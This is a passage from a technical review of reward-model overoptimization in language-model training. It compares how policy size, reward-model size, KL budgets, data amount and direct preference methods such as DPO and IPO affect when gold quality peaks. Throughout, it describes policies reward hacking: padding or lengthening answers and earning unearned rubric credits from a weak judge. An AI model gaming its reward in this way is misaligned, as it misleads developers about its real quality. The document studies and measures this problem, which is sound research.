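Heavy-tailed noise can also produce a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the effect of keeping only responses above a rising proxy threshold. If the noise is independent of quality and has light tails, the average gold reward can rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the noise has much heavier tails than the gold reward, the average eventually returns to its initial level, because almost every response above the threshold got there through an extreme error.

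However, independent noise cannot push average quality below its initial level, because a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any proxy-score threshold. If a policy ends up worse than it started, the proxy's errors must be related to what the responses contain. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

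Errors among the best responses are enough to create a peak. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies a proxy that ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the top ones. If it reverses the top 40%, a policy that keeps the 40% of responses with the highest proxy scores still has the right set, with average quality at the 80th percentile. If the policy then keeps only the highest-scoring 10%, it is left with responses between the 60th and 70th percentiles, and the average drops to the 65th. Reversing the bottom 40% instead would do no harm at this stage, because the policy no longer selects those responses.

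Such errors could affect large policies more. If nearly all of a large policy's initial responses were good enough to fall in the misranked region, its gold reward would decline from the start of training. Unlike in the noise model, its higher starting point would then not protect it from overoptimization.

### Three policies with similar training scores

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters reached similar scores from the same training judge when trained to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each answer met, and the weighted share became the reward. This judge was fairly weak, agreeing with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria.

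The panel served as the gold measure and was not used in training. The larger policies reached a higher gold reward. A developer comparing the three policies at roughly equal proxy score would conclude that larger policies overoptimize less.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured an exploitation rate. Every 25 training iterations, they identified the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. This rate is the weighted share of those new credits that all three panel members rejected. It began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size, so scale made no difference by this measure.

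The two results are compatible because the panel's reward covers the whole answer, whereas the exploitation rate covers only what has just changed. Suppose each rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria, and training raises a small policy from 40 credits to 70 and a large one from 55 to 70. If all the starting credits were deserved but half the new ones are wrong, the small policy truly meets 55 criteria and the large one 62.5. Both have an exploitation rate of 50%, but the large policy's answers are better. In the noise model, half of each policy's gain is also illusory, and the large policy has a higher gold reward at equal score.

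The panel's reward mostly leveled off rather than collapsing. It peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B, which was the last checkpoint of the 32B run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score would have lowered the panel's reward by only 0.45% to 1.81%. The 7B policy declined more on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Between steps 200 and 450, it lost a quarter of its improvement there.

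Each size had only one run, and the runs differed somewhat in length. The exploitation rate is a conservative estimate because it counts a credit only when all three panel members reject it. The panel may share some of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, though its members agreed with medical experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

### A second rubric experiment

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran a similar experiment with Qwen3 policies of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score. The researchers tested the policies on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives averages, in percent, over steps 400 to 600 for ordinary training. The proxy score is the sum of the gold score and the gap, and the last column compares the average gold score with that of the best single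 checkpoint.

| Domain and policy size | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap | Fall in gold from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7B | 66.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Medicine, 4B | 70.1 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 4.7 |
| Medicine, 8B | 68.5 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 3.0 |
| Science, 1.7B | 82.5 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 15.9 |
| Science, 4B | 88.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| Science, 8B | 87.6 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 17.1 |

The proxy scores are close enough for a rough match, especially between 4B and 8B. In both domains, larger policies had higher gold scores and smaller gaps. The fall from the peak did not shrink steadily with size, since the 4B policy lost the most points in both domains, but the 8B policy lost the least as a share of its peak.

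Yang and colleagues avoid interpreting the size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because a stricter gold judge would also create one. A fixed difference in strictness shifts a curve up or down but cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They therefore treat only divergence between the two scores during training as evidence of exploitation. Comparing gaps across policy sizes requires assuming that the difference in strictness is the same at every size. That assumption could fail if, for instance, the gold judge were especially harsh on errors typical of small models.

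### The objection to matching on a gamed score

Policies learn to exploit the proxy score, so two policies can reach the same score in different ways. One may have improved its answers while the other learned to pad them.

Yang and colleagues provide an example with policies of the same size. Their proposed remedy removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut aimed at any one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. At step 600, the shares of criteria that 8B policies trained with and without this method satisfied differed by at most 1.3 percentage points according to the training judge. But according to the gold judge, the policy trained with about half the criteria removed satisfied up to 3.6 points more in medicine and 7.3 more in science.

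But the same example also supports matching on proxy score. When two policies have the same proxy score, any difference in their independently measured gold reward reflects a difference in how far that score can be trusted, so the comparison exposes exploitation directly. Comparisons at equal KL or equal steps can do this only if the proxy score is also recorded. The gold measure must be independent of the proxy, however. If the gold model shares the proxy's blind spots, as it may in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, a policy that exploits them will look as good as one that has improved.

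Matching by reward-model score also becomes imprecise late in training. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary runs, the average training reward was between 92.7% and 98.0%. When scores are this close to the maximum, many checkpoints have almost the same score, even if their gold rewards differ considerably.

Small matching errors can matter even without a ceiling. As Raychev and colleagues' 4B policy declined under the reasoning judge, its gold rating fell by about 1.8 points for every point its proxy rating rose. A mismatch of 50 proxy points would therefore change the gold rating by about 90. The gold rating also changed unevenly, dropping from 577 to 502 between steps 450 and 460. Averaging several neighboring checkpoints is therefore safer than matching a single pair.

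## When the reward model and its data change with the policy

Comparing policy sizes at equal KL divergence, training steps or reward-model score is simplest when both policies train against the same reward model. But a developer who moves to a larger policy often trains a larger reward model too and collects new comparisons for it. The reward model's size and data both affect the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks, so a KL limit that suited the old reward model may be too high or too low for the new one.

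### How reward-model size moves the peak

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of reward-model size. They kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and used proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters. They then fitted their reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the gold reward. A single value of α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

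The formula peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), so the best KL divergence is exp(2α/β − 2). Because β is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. The table shows two hypothetical reward models with α = 1.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold gain at the peak | Gold gain at 7.4 nats | Gold gain at 20.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
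| 0.4 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 | 1.63 | 1.79 |

Cutting β by a fifth nearly triples the best KL divergence, from 7.4 to 20 nats. Using the better reward model's 20-nat budget with the worse model would lose about 18% of the available gain. Using the worse model's 7.4-nat budget with the better one would lose 9%.

The formula also implies that reward-model size makes no difference at a KL divergence of 1 nat, where log d is zero and the gain equals α. A larger reward model helps only beyond that point, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses. Comparing short training runs could therefore miss most of the benefit of a larger reward model.

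### More comparisons and newer ones

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12M parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the trends in α and β were less clean than those for reward-model size.

They also found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. A reward model that always guesses 50% has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The four passes did not improve the gold reward at all, so the reward models needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training on the same ones. Larger reward models generally improved faster above the threshold but did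 not need much less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts other findings at OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

Researchers could use validation loss to match reward models of different sizes and training data if models with the same loss were equally hard to exploit. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that they are. Raychev and colleagues found that accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading, at least when the judge is a language model. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges of the same size, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. In one experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

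The age of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Developers can pause training, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, and fit a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

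Setting the slope to zero shows that with k rounds, the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the initial policy as with a single round. Because this distance is the square root of the KL divergence, two rounds would quadruple the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. But the estimate shows how a policy could appear much less prone to overoptimization only because its developers refreshed the reward model more often.

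### A joint limit from data and KL divergence

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved combines the KL budget K with the number of comparisons M:

gain in gold reward ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is again the spread of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. A larger p means more overlap between prompts, so comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another. In the model, gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution, and each prompt's candidates are chosen at random. The initial policy contains no information about the rewards, and whoever chooses the pairs to compare does not know the rewards or the future prompts.

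The first half of the proof uses only the KL budget. The argument behind the square-root limit shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K), however much data the developers have.

The second half leaves out the KL budget and considers only how much information the data contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best response that both appears in the data and answers the prompt. On average, at most 2pM responses meet both conditions.

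Let Z be the amount by which the best of these responses exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × excess reward) over these responses. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, a case of Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

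average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The proof for the KL budget contains the same expression with K in place of log(1 + 2pM). With the best choice of t, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) here and at most σ√(2K) under the KL budget. Both limits always hold, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one.

Suppose p = 0.01. With 3,000 comparisons, 2pM is 60 and the useful KL budget is log 61, or about 4.1 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is log 6,001, or about 8.7 nats. A hundred times as much data roughly doubles the useful budget and raises the limit on the gain from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. If a team allowed 8 nats with the smaller dataset, the last 3.9 nats would not raise the limit but could still let the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

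The proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, so under its assumptions no reward model, however large, can exceed the limit. A larger reward model can only extract more of the information already in the data. Real reward models can also learn general features of good answers, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this generalization, but nobody can determine its value directly from a dataset. If p were 0.001, the useful budget with 300,000 comparisons would be 6.4 nats instead of 8.7.

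The useful budget is also an upper limit and does not predict where gold reward will peak. To show how much gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues built a dataset that compares every pair within a small set of responses. The gain they can guarantee stops growing at a KL budget of log(p√(2M)), which is about 2 nats for M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01. At that p, the guarantee does not apply below 80,000 comparisons. The upper and lower limits on the gain come within a factor of √2 of each other only when both the dataset and the KL budget are very large.

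### Testing the data law with one policy

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model to test how the best achievable gold reward depends on M. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They varied the data for proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts.

For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any N and fitted it with a + b√(log M). They also tried reweighting the responses exponentially by proxy score.

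Without label noise, R², the share of variation the formula explains, was between 0.97 and 0.99. When the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96 for the two proxy sizes they tested this way. Formulas that grow in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well. Without noise, their R² values under best-of-N were 0.992 and 0.990, and with noise log M did slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost linear in log M. For the two larger proxies without noise, however, statistical tests favored √(log M).

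A smooth curve fitted the 0.6B proxies from 600 comparisons upward, so Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons does not seem to have reappeared. The newer base models may have represented many features of good answers before they saw any comparisons.

The experiment supports the predicted height of the peak much more strongly than it supports the advice about KL budgets. Aouad and colleagues fitted the best gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurred, and their fit does not estimate p because the constants a and b are free. Every increase in comparisons also added prompts, so the results don't show how much comparing more responses to the same prompts would help.

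Most importantly, every response came from one untrained 4B policy, so the experiment did not test policy size. Reinforcement learning gradually moves a policy toward responses unlike any in the comparison data. The proxy may fail on those responses in ways that choosing among ordinary samples does not reveal.

### Larger reward models in full training runs

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's account of training a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters to preference data and used each to train the same 7B policy. They tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, in which a strong model compares a policy's answers to 500 difficult user requests with those of a baseline.

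The 72B reward model gave the best ArenaHard score after an adjustment for style, which is meant to separate an answer's substance from its presentation. With the 7B reward model, the score depended heavily on this adjustment. The policy trained with the 7B model had raised its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. The 72B model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a math competition but hardly changed performance on programming tests.

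Training against the 7B reward model also tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues got the best usable checkpoint at step 350 in one setup, at step 550 after changing how they averaged the loss, and at step 950 after also limiting extreme rewards. From the second setup to the third, the ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. These small differences suggest that the later gains came from presentation. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without such measures or a KL penalty, but the researchers showed this with a different, 8B policy, so the comparison changes both the reward model and the policy.

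These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit. But they are benchmark scores, not measurements of gold reward against KL divergence, so they cannot show how far the peak in gold reward moved.

Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy against judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters, which provides some evidence on when the peak occurs. With reasoning judges, the gold rating peaked around step 320 for the 4B judge, at step 460 for the 8B judge and at step 440 for the 14B judge. The runs ended at about step 460, so the policy might have kept improving under the 8B judge with more training. The 14B reasoning judge produced a slightly lower peak than the 8B one, but among verdict-only judges the 14B judge was clearly the best.

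Hou and colleagues compared reward models of 9B and 32B parameters. The larger one gave better results on math, science and programming, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, which tests general chat quality. They suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

### Fixed and co-scaled reward models

To isolate the effect of policy size, researchers need to train small and large policies against the same reward model, fitted to the same comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with three policies, and their runs differed only in the initial policy. Ouyang and colleagues did it too, but for practical reasons. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), their reward models of up to 175B parameters had lower validation loss but were unstable and expensive.

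Even a fixed reward model can favor policies of one size. Bai and colleagues suspected this of their reward model, which was trained mostly on responses from 52B models.

A second experiment should enlarge the policy and the reward model together, because developers often do. It shows whether the larger pair tolerates more optimization, but not which model is responsible for any difference. In the hypothetical example below, the larger policy exploits the small reward model sooner, while the larger reward model has a 20% lower β.

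| Policy | Reward model | α/β | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 2.00 | 7.4 nats |
| Large | Small | 1.80 | 5.0 nats |
| Large | Large | 2.25 | 12.2 nats |

With the reward model fixed, the larger policy overoptimizes earlier. When the reward model grows with the policy, the peak moves to a higher KL divergence, and a researcher who ran only the second experiment might conclude that larger policies are more robust.

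Raychev and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. They fitted the gold ratings with a formula in which policy size and judge size contribute independently. For verdict-only judges, each doubling of the policy corresponded to 176 rating points and each doubling of the judge to 136. Doubling both would add 312 points, more than two-fifths of them from the judge. But in every run, the policy, the judge or both had 4B parameters. No run used a larger policy with a larger judge, so the data cannot show whether a larger judge becomes more or less valuable as the policy grows.

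## Direct preference methods: the same coefficient, different KL

Direct preference methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Developers like them because they don't require reinforcement learning or generating responses during training. But they make model sizes harder to compare. One network serves as both policy and reward model, so researchers can't enlarge one while holding the other fixed. Although these methods keep the coefficient β from RLHF, two policies trained with the same β can end up at very different KL divergences.

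### From a KL penalty to a classification loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the initial policy reweighted by exp(r/β) and divided by the normalizing factor Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and the reward model's loss contains only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the expression for r into that loss cancels Z(x) and leaves

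−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log( π(winner|x) / π₀(winner|x) ) − log( π(loser|x) / π₀(loser|x) )

The margin Δ measures how much more the winner's log-probability has risen during training than the loser's. Researchers call β log(π/π₀) the implicit reward because it takes the place of the reward model's score. Training the policy then amounts to training a classifier to predict which response in each pair people preferred.

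DPO and two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), each minimize the average of some function g(βΔ) over the dataset (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

| Method | g(z), with z = βΔ | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Always pushes it up, but ever more weakly |
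| IPO | (z − 1)² | Pulls it toward 1/β from either side |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Pushes it up to 1/β, then stops |

With β = 0.1, IPO aims for a margin of 10 nats (βΔ = 1) on every pair. DPO has a finite target only if annotators disagree about the same pair. If 73% choose the first response, for example, DPO's loss is lowest at that same margin. If a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues cite the IPO paper for the argument that this stops DPO from enforcing its KL constraint effectively.

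Coefficients from different papers are not always interchangeable. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) set the IPO target to 1/(2τ), so a coefficient of 0.1 means a margin of 5 nats. Their version of the SLiC loss leaves the initial policy out of the margin and adds a separate term to keep the preferred response likely.

### Why β does not fix the KL divergence

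PPO's KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses, so it covers whatever the policy has started to write. A direct loss covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the initial policy writes the winner of a pair 1% of the time, the loser 1% of the time, and some response outside the dataset once in a million times. IPO with β = 0.1 aims to make the winner about 22,000 times as likely as the loser. Three very different policies do this equally well:

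| Trained policy | Probability of the winner | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops writing the loser, otherwise almost unchanged | 1% | 0.01 nats |
| Almost always writes the winner | Nearly 100% | 4.6 nats |
| Almost always writes the response outside the dataset | 0.01% | 13.8 nats |

All three have the same margin, so DPO and SLiC cannot tell them apart either.

Rafailov and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one prompt and three possible responses. One comparison prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and y₃ appears in neither. The total DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ), is lowest at Δ = 0. If the initial policy gives each response a probability of one third, every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability reaches this minimum. One such policy produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and has a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the initial policy. Another, as a limiting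 case, always produces y₃ and has a KL divergence of 1.10 nats. Changing β does not change which policies reach the minimum.

This example shows what the loss permits but does not predict what training will do. The initial policy already has the lowest possible loss, so training on both comparisons together would leave it unchanged. But the loss allows the same freedom on realistic datasets, because lowering the log-probabilities of a winner and a loser by the same amount does not change the margin. The probability they lose has to go to other responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss can have infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the dataset.

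The ambiguity comes from missing comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum if every response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. Developers could meet this condition for three responses, but not for every text a language model can write. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that if the initial policy covers the possible responses poorly, the KL divergence under DPO or IPO can be arbitrarily large. It also points out that the common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF usually assumes an implicit reward that is correct for every response, which no finite dataset can guarantee.

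To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose short sequences of actions. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data, often concentrating it on just a few. The trends were similar with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO runs were noisy, which the researchers attribute to the many solutions with equal loss.

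A direct loss does contain something like a KL penalty, but only near the start of training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around Δ = 0. For DPO the result is

−log σ(βΔ) ≈ log 2 − (β/2)Δ + (β²/8)Δ²

The second term increases the margin, and the third restrains it. If the responses came from the current policy, the third term would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the policy stays close to its starting point. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the third term's direction agreed well with the KL penalty's at high β, but the two diverged at low β and could become opposed.

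Their remedy gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. They tested it on a 3B Llama model that summarized Reddit posts, and a gold reward model supplied the preferences. At β = 0.01, the reweighted version of DPO stopped drifting at around d = 5.5, or 30 nats, while ordinary DPO drifted further and got worse. So even with the same model and the same β, the KL divergence depends on how the loss weights the data.

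### How β affects the speed of training

The coefficient β also affects how fast the policy learns, which can reverse its expected effect on KL. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), or −β/2 at the start of training. A smaller β should allow more drift, but it also makes each update weaker.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured this with a 4B Qwen3 model, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence ended at 0.54 nats per token with β = 0.01 and reached 0.83 with β = 0.002, but the policy hardly moved with the smallest value, β = 0.0005.

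A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose that learning effectively stops once the size of the slope falls below some threshold τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives a final margin of

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

Below β = 2τ, the slope is too small from the start, so the policy does not change. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006, which puts the largest margin near β = 0.0028. The formula predicts a margin 35% smaller at β = 0.01 than at 0.002, and the measured KL divergence was also about 35% lower. This agreement is not an independent test, because the estimate of τ comes from the same experiments, and KL need not be proportional to the margin.

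Optimizers such as Adam offset much of this effect, except at very small β. With these optimizers, KL usually rises as β falls, but developers still cannot infer KL from β alone, because the learning rate also affects it.

The training loss doesn't determine the KL divergence either. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a small β with a large margin Δ can produce the same loss as a large β with a small margin. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of about 10.

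### Three methods at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues ran the most direct test of how model size affects overoptimization in these methods. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the same task. They then trained each size with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, giving 63 configurations.

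Each run made one pass through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size at every model size. The researchers evaluated the final policy and four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the gold measure.

All three methods showed the familiar pattern of win rates rising and then falling as KL increased. Many runs with small β peaked after only about a quarter of the data, then declined while their KL divergence kept growing. A full pass took about 720 updates, so these policies peaked around update 180, shortly after the 150-update learning-rate warm-up ended. This timing is only approximate because there were so few checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar early peak in their 3B model at low β, after 30% to 40% of the data.

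With all three methods, the 1B policy reached much higher KL divergences than the larger policies under the same settings, performed poorly, and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9B policy was less prone to decline, and with IPO its KL divergence stayed much lower and it showed little or no overoptimization. For the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC, which is consistent with its fixed target for the margin.

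Rafailov and colleagues suggest one reason small values of β do more harm. A language model trained with DPO can be viewed as estimating, at each token, how much reward the rest of the response will bring. Those estimates depend on the values of possible next tokens, including ones that never occur in the data. As β shrinks, the estimates give more weight to the highest of these values, which is often an overestimate. The policy can therefore exploit errors about unseen text even though it generates no text during training.

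The researchers also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data do not show that direct methods follow the reinforcement-learning curve rather than the best-of-n one.

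The measurements are fairly noisy. Each configuration had a single run, and each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%. The broad difference between 1B and 6.9B is more credible than any single comparison because it appears across three methods and many values of β. Humps also appeared in the paper's experiment with a 2B Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, so they are not limited to Pythia or to summarization, but that experiment did not compare model sizes.

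### More KL, or worse results at equal KL?

It is easy to read two different claims into these results: that small models reach a higher KL than large ones at the same β, and that small models do worse at the same KL.

There is clear evidence that small models reach a higher KL divergence at the same β. That difference alone could make a small policy look fragile when, as in a comparison at equal steps, it may only have moved further along the same gold curve.

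It is less certain whether small models do worse at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues plot win rates against d for all three sizes, but they base their conclusions about size on runs with equal settings and do not report how much the sizes differ at overlapping KL values. The larger models clearly outperformed the 1B model across a wide range of β. If all three sizes had shared one curve, some 1B runs at high β or early checkpoints should have come close to the larger models' best results.

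However, a lower win rate at equal KL does not necessarily mean more overoptimization. The 1B model probably wrote worse summaries before preference training, in which case its win rate would be lower even at zero KL. A better test would subtract each model's initial win rate and compare where the curves peak and how steeply they fall. The 1B model's almost immediate decline suggests a peak at lower KL, but its rapid drift could also explain why the decline came so early in training. The 6.9B policy's KL grew little under IPO, so its win rate at higher KL is unknown.

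In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare offline and online IPO training of T5 models at matched KL. The offline version learned from a fixed set of pairs, while the online version generated new pairs during training and had a separate preference model label them. An 11B preference model served as the gold standard.

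Win rates rose and then fell for both the 770M and 3B policies. They peaked at a similar KL divergence, and the larger policy generally had the higher peak. This is consistent with small models doing worse at equal KL, but not with their starting to decline at a lower KL. Tang and colleagues caution that the KL values of the two sizes are not strictly comparable, because each measures distance from a different initial policy. They also used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger models, which matters less when comparing by KL than by training steps.

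At a given policy size, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL. The advantage shrank only slowly as Tang and colleagues enlarged the policy from 770M to 11B.

Later work has mostly examined the causes of overoptimization in direct methods, and no larger offline test of model size at matched KL seems to have followed. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) covers models from 135M to 8B parameters, but compares each trained model with its own starting point, so the opponent differs at each size. Its new method reached a win rate of 62% at 1B and 63.4% at 8B, but the paper warns against comparing these figures across sizes. Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs covered several sizes with a common gold measure, but their KL records are too unreliable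 to compare the models at equal KL.

### A policy that is also the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a strong size effect, which appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. The studies covered similar ranges of sizes (1B and 6.9B in Rafailov, 1.2B and 6B in Gao), so the range cannot explain the difference.

A more likely reason is that Gao and colleagues trained both policies against the same proxy reward model. Under DPO, each policy's implicit reward model is the same size as the policy, 1B or 6.9B. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger reward model, which is harder to exploit. The size effect in direct methods might come largely from the reward model, even if policy size has little effect when the reward model is fixed.

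Tang and colleagues' online runs fit this explanation, because both policy sizes used the same preference model and peaked at a similar KL. Their offline runs fit it less well, because a larger implicit reward model should have moved the peak to a higher KL, and they saw no clear shift. A fourfold difference in size may have been too small for a shift to be visible, and the plots combine runs with several learning rates and coefficients, so the peak positions are only approximate.

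Policies also classify preferences less accurately than separate preference models of the same size. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference models classified about 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The researchers suggest that predicting a preference from two response probabilities is harder to learn. Their preference model also takes both responses as input together, whereas a policy evaluates each one separately.

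Another possible cause is that a fixed dataset suits one model size better than another. Tang and colleagues varied the source of the response pairs and found that offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the initial policy. Using two responses from a much better policy hardly helped. If the responses in a shared dataset are typical of a large model but unusual for a small one, the small model will learn less from them. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task reduces this mismatch, but a 1B model may still imitate the data less closely than a 6.9B model.

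### Small models rely more on length

Rafailov and colleagues also found that model size affects which features of a response the implicit reward correlates with. People often prefer longer summaries, so a model can classify many pairs correctly by length alone. For each policy, the researchers fitted a straight line relating log(π/π₀) to response length on held-out prompts and calculated R², the share of variation in the log-ratio that length explains.

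Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. Since higher KL generally went with less reliance on length, the 1B model's higher KL is unlikely to be the reason for its greater reliance. Some relationship with length is inevitable at every model size because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

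Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity, or a limited KL budget, learns simple features first and extrapolates from them. If so, a small policy may exploit length while a large one at the same KL has learned something closer to quality. This would be a difference in overoptimization, not just in drift. But the regression measures only how closely the implicit reward follows length, not how much quality the policy loses as a result.

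Adding a length penalty to the training of the 2.8B model changed the relationship between KL and quality, but the model still overoptimized. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, though the policy did worse than the standard one at low KL budgets.

### No usable score to match on

Under PPO, researchers can compare two policies at equal scores from the same reward model. Direct methods provide only an implicit reward, which is different for each policy. This implicit reward also omits the term β log Z(x), so its values have no common zero across prompts.

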